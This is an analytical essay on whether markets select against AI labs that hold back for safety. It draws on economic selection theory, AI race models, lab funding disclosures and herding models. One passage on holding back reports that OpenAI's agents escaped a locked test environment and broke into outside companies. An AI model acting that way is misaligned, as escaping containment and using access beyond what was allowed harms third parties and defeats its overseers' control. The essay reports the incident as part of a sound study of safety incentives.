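# Do Capital and Talent Markets Penalise AI Labs That Hold Back for Safety?

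## What it means for markets to select against caution

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability available. They spend very large sums on computing power and compete for a small pool of researchers. Several also warn that their technology could do serious harm, and occasionally one slows down or withholds a model for that reason. Markets select against caution when money, staff or customers move from more cautious firms to less cautious ones, so that the less cautious come to dominate. Banks and investment funds have long faced a version of this problem, because a firm that refuses a profitable risk can lose clients years before the risk causes losses.

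Many people inside the labs believe their employers are in this position. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes a 2026 petition, "Pacing the Frontier", in which more than 1,200 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international framework for slowing development. The signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any single lab from slowing down alone. The petition is good evidence of what employees expect, but weaker evidence of what would happen, because few labs have tried slowing down and a company that would rather not has an obvious reason to make the same argument.

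### What counts as holding back

To hold back is to reduce risk by slowing training, delaying or restricting a release, or moving computing power from capability work to safety work. There are recent cases of most of these. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause model training. In April 2026 Anthropic announced but did not release Claude Mythos, a model that could find security flaws nobody had noticed in nearly two decades. Restrictions are more common than pauses. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

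Much safety work is product development. A bank buying a coding assistant, for example, will pay more for one that follows instructions and does not invent facts. A lab that improves reliability in these ways should gain customers whether or not markets penalise caution. A rough test is whether a firm that cared only about its own revenue would have done the same work. If so, the work's success is not evidence that markets reward caution.

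The test is hard to apply in some cases. A filter against biological weapons protects strangers, but it also protects the company from scandal and lawsuits. Motives are hard to observe too, since a lab that is short of chips may delay a release and cite safety. So for any claimed act of caution, it is useful to ask what the lab gave up in sales, time or computing power.

### Selection, incentive and imitation

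An industry can become less cautious in three ways that are easy to confuse.

Selection moves resources between firms. If a cautious lab keeps its policy and its funders and engineers leave for a rival, the industry becomes less cautious even though no firm has changed its behaviour. Incentives change behaviour within a firm, when managers expect a penalty for caution and abandon it before anyone has left. Managers may also imitate a successful rival without expecting any such penalty. Because they cannot tell which of its habits produced the success, they copy several, perhaps including its quick releases.

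Selection, incentive and imitation leave different evidence and call for different remedies. Under selection, money or people should move between firms whose policies stay the same. Under incentive, a firm changes its policy and the money stays where it is. The feared penalty is then hard to check, because the firm never gave its funders the chance to impose it. Under imitation, firms should copy a rival after it visibly succeeds, including habits that had nothing to do with its success. If managers overestimate the penalty, better information about how funders behave might restore some caution. It would do little against true selection, since the next cautious lab would shrink too.

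In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950), the classic account of selection among firms, the economist Armen Alchian argued that firms cannot maximise profit under uncertainty, because any action has a range of possible outcomes and nobody knows beforehand which one will occur. The market selects on realised profit, so profitable firms survive and loss-making firms disappear, whatever they intended. Alchian illustrated this with thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road are still moving, and an onlooker might think they had planned well, although the environment selected them without their having adapted to it.

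Alchian also argues that survival depends on being better than actual competitors, not on meeting any absolute standard, so a whole industry can be careless and still have winners. The more uncertain the world, the more likely profits are to go to "venturesome and lucky" firms rather than careful ones. He warns against inferring skill from a long record of success, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. If two million people paired off to toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day, and each pair stopped once the winner of the first toss no longer led, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, on luck alone.

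In the theory, managers also copy whatever successful firms have in common, partly to avoid making a decision that would be inexcusable if it went wrong. Managers who depart from common practice are seen as innovators if they succeed and as reckless if they fail.

Alchian's mechanism fits AI imperfectly because it needs many varied firms for the market to choose among, and there are only a handful of frontier labs. One founder's decision or one large contract can therefore matter more than any general tendency, and incentive and imitation may produce much of the effect that selection produces among thousands of small firms. Labs can also survive years of losses as long as someone keeps funding them. Such a lab's survival depends on its funders' guess about future profit, and realised profit matters mainly because it affects that guess.

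### Why a good record can mislead

Markets will tend to select against caution when its drawbacks appear early, its benefits come late or rarely or go largely to other people, and resources go to those with visible results.

A made-up example with two investment funds shows how strong the effect can be. The careful fund earns 4% every year. The risky fund earns 7% in most years, but each year it has a 5% chance of losing 60% of its value. Its expected yearly return is 0.95 × 7% − 0.05 × 60% = 3.65%, which is less than the careful fund earns. An investor who knew these odds and wanted the higher average return would choose the careful fund. But investors usually see only past returns, and the risky fund's chance of going *n* years without a loss is 0.95 to the power *n*.

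| Length of record | Chance the risky fund shows no loss | $100 in the risky fund, if no loss | $100 in the risky fund, average of all outcomes | $100 in the careful fund |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 77% | $140 | $120 | $122 |
| 10 years | 60% | $197 | $143 | $148 |
| 20 years | 36% | $387 | $205 | $219 |

With a hundred funds of each kind, about 77 of the risky ones will have beaten every careful fund in each of the first five years, so they will fill the top of any league table. Investors who move their money to the funds with the best five-year records will nearly all choose risky ones. A risky fund with nine good years and one bad one turns $100 into about $74, but investors have often moved their money in before the bad year comes.

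Waiting longer helps less than one might hope. Suppose an investor initially thinks a fund earning 7% is equally likely to be the risky fund or a truly better one with no hidden danger. Ten years without a large loss should lower the probability of hidden danger only from 50% to about 37%. The risk of such a rare but very large loss is called tail risk, and a short record gives little information about it.

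So far, the fund's own investors bear the whole loss, and they make a mistake because they lack information. If half of the loss instead falls on outsiders, the fund loses 30% in a bad year rather than 60%, and its expected return rises to 5.15%. Even fully informed investors will now prefer it to the careful fund, so disclosure won't change their minds. This version seems to fit the AI case better than the first, at least for the worst outcomes.

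*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic tells prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A shareholder can lose no more than the price of the shares. Everyone else bears the rest of the loss, and the part created by one lab's speed is a hazard externality.

How far the three conditions hold for AI is partly an empirical question. A lab that delays a release loses sales within weeks. The benefit of waiting is an accident that does not happen, and Bengio and colleagues find that evidence on AI risks is slow to emerge and difficult to assess. Some dangers do become apparent quickly, however. OpenAI's escaped agents did visible damage and stopped the company's own training, so in that case more care beforehand would soon have benefited OpenAI itself.

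### Who funds the labs

Whether resources follow visible results depends on who supplies them. A funder is anyone who provides a lab with capital: venture funds, technology companies, chip suppliers, sovereign funds, lenders and public shareholders. Some funders also sell to the labs. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Scaling AI for everyone* (2026) announced $110 billion of new investment, at a valuation of $730 billion before the new money. Amazon, which rents out computing power, put in $50 billion. The chipmaker Nvidia and the Japanese investment group SoftBank put in $30 billion each.

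Anthropic raised $65 billion in a private round that valued it at $965 billion, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* (2026). In November public shareholders also began funding it, through a record $81.3 billion share sale, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Google DeepMind, by contrast, belongs to Google's parent company and can draw on the profits of an established business, so it has to persuade its parent rather than a new set of investors every year.

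Anthropic's accounts complicate the common claim that labs cannot cover their costs from revenue. They became public in October 2026 with its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports a net loss of $80.7 billion. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes that loss not to spending but to notes that the company had to revalue as its share price rose, and reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion for the first half of the year. Anthropic still held $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised.

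Anthropic can pay its current bills, but its revenue alone probably cannot cover the computing power it has promised to buy. Mowshowitz puts those commitments at roughly $800 billion, while Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, attaches a $441 billion "asterisk" to the accounts. Third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, so the commitments equal between six and twelve years of sales. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes that the company owes the money whatever happens, while its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore has to keep growing or find funders to fill the gap, and a long voluntary pause would make both harder.

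OpenAI looks more dependent on outside money. In October it cut the target for a new funding round by $10 billion, to about $20 billion, after some investors reduced their commitments (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI funding round target cut to $20bn as investors pull back*). This happened during a general sell-off in AI shares, so it is poor evidence on whether markets penalise caution. *OpenAI struggles to raise US$ 20 billion and postpones IPO* (Radar Digital, 2026) puts the company's operating losses at nearly 24 times Anthropic's, but Radar Digital is a minor outlet and the exact ratio may not be reliable.

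### Two opposing theses

The strong thesis is that only profit-maximisers stay at the frontier. Only technology companies and the largest investors can meet the cost of computing power. They want a return and could back a rival instead, so on this view they will not commit billions to a model that the lab might withhold for reasons beyond its legal liability. A lab founded for the sake of safety must therefore act as a profit-maximiser or lose its place to one that does. If the thesis is right, caution is not just expensive, and a lab's founding purpose and board make almost no difference to what it does when safety and profit conflict.

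Anthropic's filing partly supports the thesis. On Mowshowitz's reading, the company will not slow down on its own, plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and says it will lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build their successors. But a company writes such a filing to sell shares, so it shows what Anthropic thinks investors want to hear, which is better evidence of incentive than of selection.

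The thesis goes back to Milton Friedman's 1953 argument that firms which do not maximise returns lose resources, and survive only if someone outside keeps adding more. Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model this mathematically and get nearly the opposite result. In their model, a firm has uncertain earnings and goes bankrupt when its capital runs out. Each extra dollar it keeps earns less than the one before, so a profit-maximising owner keeps capital only up to some critical level and pays out the rest. Because capital never grows past that level, a run of losses is certain to bankrupt the firm in finite time. A firm that pays out less than it earns on average, and lets its capital grow, has some chance of surviving for ever.

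Such an owner still has to find investors. In the model, if investors require a return equal to the most that the best firms could deliver, only profit-maximisers get funded. If investors require less, there is some slack, which an owner can spend on something other than their returns. The strong thesis is therefore partly a claim that frontier labs have no slack.

However, the model does not refute the thesis for AI. In the model, caution means keeping a cash reserve, which is very different from withholding a product. Its firms do not race each other, so none loses a market by being late. Its result also concerns the very long run, whereas the contest between labs may be over in a few years.

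The opposing thesis is that caution attracts money, staff and customers. Businesses may prefer a supplier they trust with their data and operations, and Bengio and colleagues warn that misuse and malfunctions can erode trust and hinder adoption. Researchers who fear the technology may accept less pay to work for managers they think share their fear. Some funders may want a lab that is unlikely to cause a disaster that leads to regulation of the whole industry.

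Anthropic is the usual example. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, a US company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this status could lead some investors to discount the shares. In November, the shares sold above the expected price range, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026). This price doesn't show whether markets penalise caution, because investors may have paid it for the company's caution, in spite of it, or in the belief that Anthropic would not hold back when it mattered. Distinguishing these explanations requires cases in which a lab gave up something of value for safety, and a record of what its funders, staff and customers did next.

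## How rivalry between labs sets the cost of holding back

A lab that delays loses sales in the meantime, and any further loss depends on how much a lead over its rivals is worth. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons why a lead might last. Users' prompts and corrections help a lab improve its model, and the better model attracts more users. A lab with a better internal model can use it to write code for the next one. Customers who have built their work around one company's AI agent find it costly to switch. Training costs are also rising so fast that a market of a given size can support fewer and fewer labs. Funding seems to follow capability too, since the valuations of the leading private labs have historically doubled about every six months. Some of these advantages may be weak, however. User data is worth little if rivals can get similar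 data, or if a model soon stops improving with more of it.

A useful measure of competitive pressure is how much a lab's chance of winning rises if it goes a little faster or takes a little less care. If the rise is large, even a short delay greatly reduces the lab's chance of winning. A lab can hold back with little loss, even with many rivals, if the rise is small, perhaps because customers will readily switch to a better model that comes later.

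### The first race model

Formal work on AI races largely starts with *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models *n* teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity, so at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

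Suppose the teams choose their safety levels before they know anyone's capability, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*μ*, so the competitive pressure is 1/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, which makes the gain *εse*/*μ*. The cost is a riskier AI in the cases where the team would have won anyway. These have probability 1/*n*, so the cost is *ε*/*n*. In equilibrium, where no team gains by changing its choice alone, the gain equals the cost and

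*s* = *μ*/(*en*),

or *s* = 1 if *μ* is at least *en*. With two teams, full enmity and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams instead had half as much enmity, it would be zero.

In this version of the model, adding teams lowers each team's chance of winning, so each has less reason to care how safe its own AI would be. Adding teams does not make the slope steeper.

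Information about capabilities mostly raises the risk of disaster. In the two-team example, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% once the teams know their own capabilities, and it is also 67% if they know each other's. A leader who sees a rival close behind will cut safety to stay in front. But when capability matters much more than risk-taking and each team knows only its own capability, extra teams reduce the danger, because the winner is then likely to be a very capable team that had no need to cut safety.

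### Why labs race in Gan's model

The teams in this early model choose only once, and the model doesn't include how long a race would last. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds time, computing power and a danger that accumulates. Each lab divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research, with shares of 45%, 50% and 5% at full speed. The race begins with a model that can automate machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

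Total computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling the amount used for research only doubles its pace. A lab that cuts its research share from 50% to 25% therefore finishes in about 22 months instead of 18, a shorter delay than one might expect.

At each moment, the rate at which a catastrophe may occur is

*λ* = [*h*(*F*) + *k*(*F*) × *Ḟ*] × e^(−*S*).

Here *F* is capability, *Ḟ* is how fast it grows and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. The first term, *h*, is the danger of using a model of that capability. The second is the danger of training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, so this term is zero during a pause. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. Adding up *λ* over the whole race gives the cumulative hazard *H*, and the probability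 of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*).

A lab that goes slower reaches each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but it spends more months there. Gan calls the net fall in *H* from one more month of delay the "value of a month". For labs that put half their computing power into research, it is 0.083, or 8.3% a month. As the labs slow down, the value of a further month falls, and they stop slowing when it is less than what they would gain from speed. For *N* labs, that gain has three parts.

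The first is discounting. Money is worth *r* = 0.25% more for each month earlier it arrives. A single owner of all the labs would count this too.

The second is the hazard externality. A catastrophe at any lab destroys the value of all of them, but each lab counts only its own loss. With three labs, that is a third of the industry's loss, so each lab requires three times as much safety to justify a month's delay as it would if it counted the whole loss. This adds (*N* − 1)*r*, or 0.50%, to the safety gain each lab requires.

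The third part of the cost comes from the contest between labs. A lab may win a prize for commercial leadership, on top of the value it would keep if it lost. Each month of head start multiplies its odds against a rival by e^*κ*, and Gan sets *κ* at 0.075. A lab one year ahead of two level rivals then wins with probability 55%, compared with 33% if all three are level. The contest adds *κ*(*N* − 1)*π* to the cost, where *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake. With three labs and *π* at one half, this comes to 7.5%. An industry-wide slowdown would remove this part, because delaying every lab equally leaves their odds unchanged.

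The sum is about 8.3% a month, and the contest is by far the largest part of it. The table gives the results for three labs. The 37-month figure comes from Gan's formula for arrival dates.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Research share | Length of race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs race | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Labs race, but each counts in full the hazard its own research adds | 2.75 | 3.1% | about 37 months | 33% |
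| Labs choose separately, but speed wins no prize | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One common rule binds every lab | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The share of the danger attributed to the contest depends on whether the contest or the hazard externality is removed first. Removing the contest first closes 91% of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing it second closes 39%, and the average is 65%. The order matters because the two forces multiply. A lab that ignores two thirds of the harm gives every gain from speed, including the prize, three times as much weight relative to the harm.

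These numbers describe a scenario. The 75% probability and the 18 months are judgments that Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a group that writes AI scenarios. Gan also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into research, and sets *κ* to produce that share. Gan therefore attributes to the contest any racing that the other two forces can't explain. Nobody has measured how much a month's lead changes a lab's chance of winning. The model's result of 69 months depends on its assumptions.

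The conclusion about the contest depends on the assumed danger. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%, the contest's average share falls to 44%. Below about 12%, discounting and the hazard externality alone would push labs past the assumed research share, so the model would not need the contest to explain their behaviour. Surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5% to 10%. Gan reasonably replies that the probability for an all-out race should be higher than an estimate covering all possible futures. Still, if the danger of even an all-out race is around 10%, the model implies that labs would race without any prize for being first.

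### What one lab loses by slowing down alone

If one of the three labs alone adopts the common rule's research share of 0.06%, its rivals cut theirs only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

Gan's formulas also imply that slowing reduces the lab's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 1% and its expected payoff by roughly a fifth. If the lab makes a milder cut, reducing its research share from 50% to 10%, its chance of the prize falls to about 19%, but its expected payoff falls by only about 2%. The payoff falls so little because the chance of avoiding a catastrophe, which would leave nothing to collect, rises from 25% to 32%.

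So a lab's market position can weaken badly while its expected value hardly changes. Funders and staff who judge by visible results would notice only the lost position. This result depends on the very high assumed danger. If the danger were smaller and the competition the same, a delay would improve the chance of survival less, and slowing down would reduce the lab's expected value more.

The model also excludes customer revenue during the race from a lab's payoff and includes no funders who could leave, though both matter a great deal to real labs.

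Moving computing power to safety reduces the risk of catastrophe much less if labs remain free to race. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs respond by moving all the computing power that still served customers into capability research. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%, but it would fall to 4% if a common rule also governed speed. Gan expects that the White House Accord of September 2026 will not slow the race, because it audits safety but does not limit speed.

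### Whether rivals can slow down together

In Gan's model, each lab picks one research share and keeps it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, instead let two firms watch each other and change how fast they advance at any time. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. A catastrophe that ends both firms' profits becomes possible only once the more advanced firm passes this threshold. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

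Whether the firms race depends on the effective hazard, which is the constant rate of catastrophe at which a permanent race would have the same value to them as it actually does. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the firms cannot sustain a slower pace if the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5, because they value the extra growth more than the lost safety. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α* = 1, a leader gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival always races, so permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Pacing is an equilibrium in this range.

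When the effective hazard is between 0.5 and 1, both racing and pacing are equilibria. Both firms would prefer to pace themselves, but neither wants to do so against a rival that will race regardless. In one example with an effective hazard of 0.9, a leader facing such a rival earns 0.3448 per unit of its initial profit if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows until the rival catches up. This penalty for caution is only 1.5%, but it is enough to keep both firms racing. In this range, a small change in what each firm expects of the other could matter more than a large change in the prize.

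Secrecy makes cooperation harder. If a firm can develop models internally before its rival finds out, it can build a lead that the rival's later response won't undo. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the rival finds out soon enough. Armstrong and colleagues found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once, so they can use information only to judge how close the race is. Firms that can respond to each other can also use it to deter cheating. Real labs respond to each other's releases, which makes the newer model more realistic on this point.

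In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) are more pessimistic about whether danger restrains firms. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between safety and speed in a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that performs a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. Beyond a critical market size, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. According to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda's explanation is that a firm outside the race would suffer the catastrophe anyway, so it may as well try to win.

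In Fudenberg and Koh's model, enough danger rules out permanent racing, while in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, firms can keep racing for something they expect to hurt them. The results appear to differ because of how much danger a firm removes by slowing down. Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced AI model is dangerous, so a leader who pauses reduces the danger immediately, at least until its rival catches up. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, if a firm drops out, its rivals still create the danger. The first model fits a lab with a clear lead, and the second fits one of several labs that are nearly level.

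The models also disagree about whether caution spreads. According to UChicago Harris, a firm that credibly commits to moving carefully should lead its competitors to slow down too. In Gan's model, when the labs are close to level, rivals respond to a small slowdown by slowing too only if the prize is more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps without it, where *N* is the number of labs. For two labs that multiple is zero, so caution always spreads. For three labs it is 3, exactly the multiple Gan assumes, and for five it is 15. It is therefore much more plausible that one careful lab will slow the others in a two-lab race than in a crowded one.

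More money does not necessarily make a lab less careful. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it can raise or lower the risk depending on whether the industry is above or below the critical market size. With few competitors, better-funded firms may be able to afford both speed and safety.

### A race between people

These models assume that firms calculate correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, looked at what people actually do in a simple race. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played a company competing against one other company. In every round, both players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half.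 Unsafe also earned more points immediately:

| Player's choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending with each further round. The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied shared them. But a player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the game. The chance of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

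Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that people facing a maximum risk of 90% would play Safe more often than people facing 60%, but they did not. People's willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task didn't predict their choices either. The payoffs may explain part of this. In a nine-round game against someone who always plays Safe, a player who also always plays Safe earns 59 points. Playing Unsafe just once puts the player half a step ahead, which is enough to win the whole prize, and raises expected earnings to about 99 points. A high maximum risk does little to discourage this because a single Unsafe choice carries only a 10% chance of a setback, even in the highest-risk group.

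The odds that a player chose Unsafe roughly doubled if the rival had chosen it in the previous round, but the effect was weaker and not quite statistically significant in the analysis planned beforehand.

The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each further step a player was behind raised that player's odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This effect was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113), and the researchers examined it only after their original predictions had failed. For players who had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

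The experiment provides little evidence of how large such effects would be in firms. Every participant had a rival, so there was no group developing alone against which to measure the effect of competition. The setback hurt only the player who took the risk, so there was no hazard externality. The participants were individuals with two minutes for each decision, while a lab's managers answer to a board and to funders. The experiment does support one step in the race models, that people who see a rival cut corners tend to cut them too, even at their own risk.

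### When competition makes products safer

Competition can also push firms towards safety. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models competing businesses that use the same provider's language model. A travel agency's chatbot, for example, might give a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, and the agency would pay for the mistake. Extra safety training lowers that cost, and an agency with lower costs can take business from its rivals. Each agency therefore invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

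The size of the effect depends on the number of firms, *m*, and on how easily customers can substitute one firm's product for another's, *γ*, which runs from 0 to 1. A firm's gain from cutting its accident costs is (2 + *γ*(*m* − 2))/(2 − *γ*) times the industry's gain. With *γ* = 0.5, that ratio is 1.3 for two firms and 2.3 for five.

This is the same business stealing that speeds up the labs in Gan's model, where a lab takes the prize from its rivals by being early. Rivalry pushes firms towards whichever quality wins business, and here a firm takes customers by being safe.

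Tsoy's result gives only limited support to the idea that markets reward cautious labs. The model excludes catastrophic risk and covers only accidents that a firm interested solely in revenue would want to prevent. Stronger competition can even reduce total investment in safety, because it also reduces the profits that make the investment worthwhile. The provider, which is the firm in the lab's position, may invest too little because it must bargain over its fees and keeps only part of the benefit from a safer AI model.

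Choi and colleagues ask when competition makes firms launch too early. Two firms each have a product that may be unsafe. They can launch it now, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately and perhaps launch later. They may launch too early or wait too long to maximise their joint profit. If private tests are poor and the two products share the same flaws, each firm may wait for the other to launch first and learn from the result. If tests are good and the first to launch keeps a larger share of the market, both may launch before testing. For a given first-mover advantage, the problem is rushing when risk is lower and excessive waiting when it is higher. At very high risk, neither firm launches early, which is also best for their joint profit. The model assumes that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product without further damage, so it applies better to failures like a faulty chatbot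 than to a loss of control over AI.

A made-up example shows when firms begin to rush. Suppose each product has an independent 10% chance of being unsafe, private tests are perfect, and an unsafe product costs its maker ten times what a safe one earns in a period. A firm that launches alone without testing expects to lose 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 in the first period. If both launch, they share the market and the losses, and each expects to lose 0.05. A firm that launches first is rewarded in the second period, when it keeps a share *k* of the market instead of half. It gets this reward only if both products are safe, which has probability 0.81, so the expected reward is 0.81 × (*k* − 0.5).

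If the first mover keeps less than about 56% of the market, both firms test before launching. If it keeps more than about 62%, both launch untested, although both would earn more if both waited. Between these thresholds, each firm does what it expects the other to do. Making the two products more alike lowers the thresholds slightly, because it becomes more likely that both are safe and the lead is worth having.

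## Why managers copy each other when their reputations are at stake

The race models treat each lab as a single decision-maker weighing its own gains and losses. In practice managers make the decisions, and their careers depend on how those decisions look to employers, boards or clients. Keynes wrote in *The general theory of employment, interest and money* (1936) that when a long-term investor goes against the crowd, others put success down to rashness and show little mercy for failure. Worldly wisdom, he wrote, teaches that "it is better for reputation to fail conventionally than to succeed unconventionally". This does not explain why employers who want good decisions would forgive a mistake because other people made it too.

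### Two managers and one project

*Herd Behavior and Investment* (Scharfstein and Stein, 1990) models reputational herding, in which managers rationally copy others' decisions because being wrong alone harms a career more than being wrong along with others.

Two managers, Ana and Ben, each decide whether to invest in the same project. Ana chooses first and Ben sees her choice. Each also has a private signal, good or bad, such as the conclusion of an analyst's report. An able manager's signal contains real information about the project, while an unable manager's signal is noise. Nobody, including the managers, knows which managers are able. Employers see both choices, later learn whether the project was good, and then revise their opinion of each manager. Ana and Ben care only about this opinion.

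The model also assumes that two able managers receive the same signal, because both observe the same part of the truth. If that part is misleading, it misleads them both. An unable manager's mistakes are unrelated to anyone else's. A shared mistake is therefore some evidence that both managers are able and were unlucky.

Moreno de Barreda (2011), in *Reputational Herding*, gives formulas for a simple version in which the project is equally likely to succeed or fail. Suppose that half of all managers are able, and that an able manager's signal is right 80% of the time. Ana invests, Ben follows a bad signal and refuses, and the project succeeds. How likely is it that Ben is able? There are four equally likely combinations of ability, and each gives a different chance of the signals Ana and Ben received:

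- If both are able, their signals cannot differ, so the chance is 0.
- If only Ana is able, it is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
- If only Ben is able, it is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.
- If neither is able, it is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The probability that Ben is able is 0.1/0.75, or about 13%. The same method gives the probabilities in the other cases, assuming that employers take each choice to reveal the manager's signal.

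| How Ben's choice turned out | Probability that Ben is able |
|---|---|
| Right, with Ana | 65% |
| Right, alone | 53% |
| Wrong, with Ana | 46% |
| Wrong, alone | 13% |

Ben's reputation suffers very little if he and Ana are both wrong, since employers started out thinking there was only a 50% chance that he was able. He also gains very little if he disagrees with her and is right, because their disagreement has already ruled out the possibility that both managers are able.

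Now suppose Ana has invested and Ben has a bad signal. The two signals cancel out, so the project has a 50% chance of success. If Ben refuses, he is equally likely to be right alone or wrong alone, and his expected reputation is 33%. If he invests and employers assume he had a good signal, his expected reputation is 56%. Employers who understand this will realise that he would invest whatever his signal, so they learn nothing from his choice and his reputation stays at 50%. That is still better than 33%, so he invests despite his bad signal.

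This can be expensive for Ben's employer. Suppose success earns $1 million and failure loses $1.5 million. After one good signal the chance of success is 65%, so Ana's investment earns $125,000 on average. Ben's has only a 50% chance and loses $250,000 on average, so he wouldn't make it with his own money.

Managers who choose later also copy Ana, so a whole industry can end up relying on one signal that is right 65% of the time. With many managers, someone who could see all the private signals would find about three quarters pointing the same way, and would be right 80% of the time by following the majority.

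### Herding without shared mistakes

Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in their 2000 comment on *Herd Behavior and Investment* that herding usually does not depend on able managers making the same mistakes. Scharfstein and Stein had believed that it did. Shared mistakes are necessary in the two-signal model only when managers can learn nothing about their own ability from a signal alone. In the example above, this requires the project to start with exactly a 50% chance of success.

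Suppose instead that the chance of success starts at 60% and that able managers' signals are independent. Ana invests and Ben gets a bad signal. The two signals cancel out again, so Ben still puts the chance of success at 60%. Employers will put the chance that he is able at 62% if his choice turns out right and 29% if it turns out wrong. His expected reputation is therefore 48% if he invests and 42% if he refuses. He invests, even if a failure would lose twice as much as a success would earn, which would make the investment lose money on average.

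Ben's reputation depends on which outcome is more likely, but his employer's interest also depends on how large the loss would be. If success had a 90% chance and employers judged him in the same way, Ben could expect a reputation of 58% from investing and 32% from refusing. These figures would be the same whether failure cost a little or destroyed the company. A manager who warns of a rare disaster will therefore probably look wrong, even when the warning is justified. The model leaves out the possibility that employers punish large losses more than small ones, which would weaken this effect.

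### Copying because others may know something

People also copy each other when nobody is judging them. In an information cascade, they ignore their own information because other people's earlier choices seem to reflect better information. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) is one of the original accounts, and *Herd Behavior in Financial Markets* (Bikhchandani and Sharma, 2001) gives a simple example.

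Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo decide in turn whether to invest their own money. Their signals are independent and equally accurate, and success is as likely as failure. Ana's signal is good, so she invests. Ben sees her choice and invests too if his signal is good. If it is bad, he is indifferent and tosses a coin. Cleo sees that both have invested, but her own signal is bad. It cancels out Ana's good signal, and Ben is more likely to have had a good signal than a bad one, so Cleo invests. She would have invested with either signal, so others can't infer hers from her choice. Everyone after her is in the same position, so later choices add no information.

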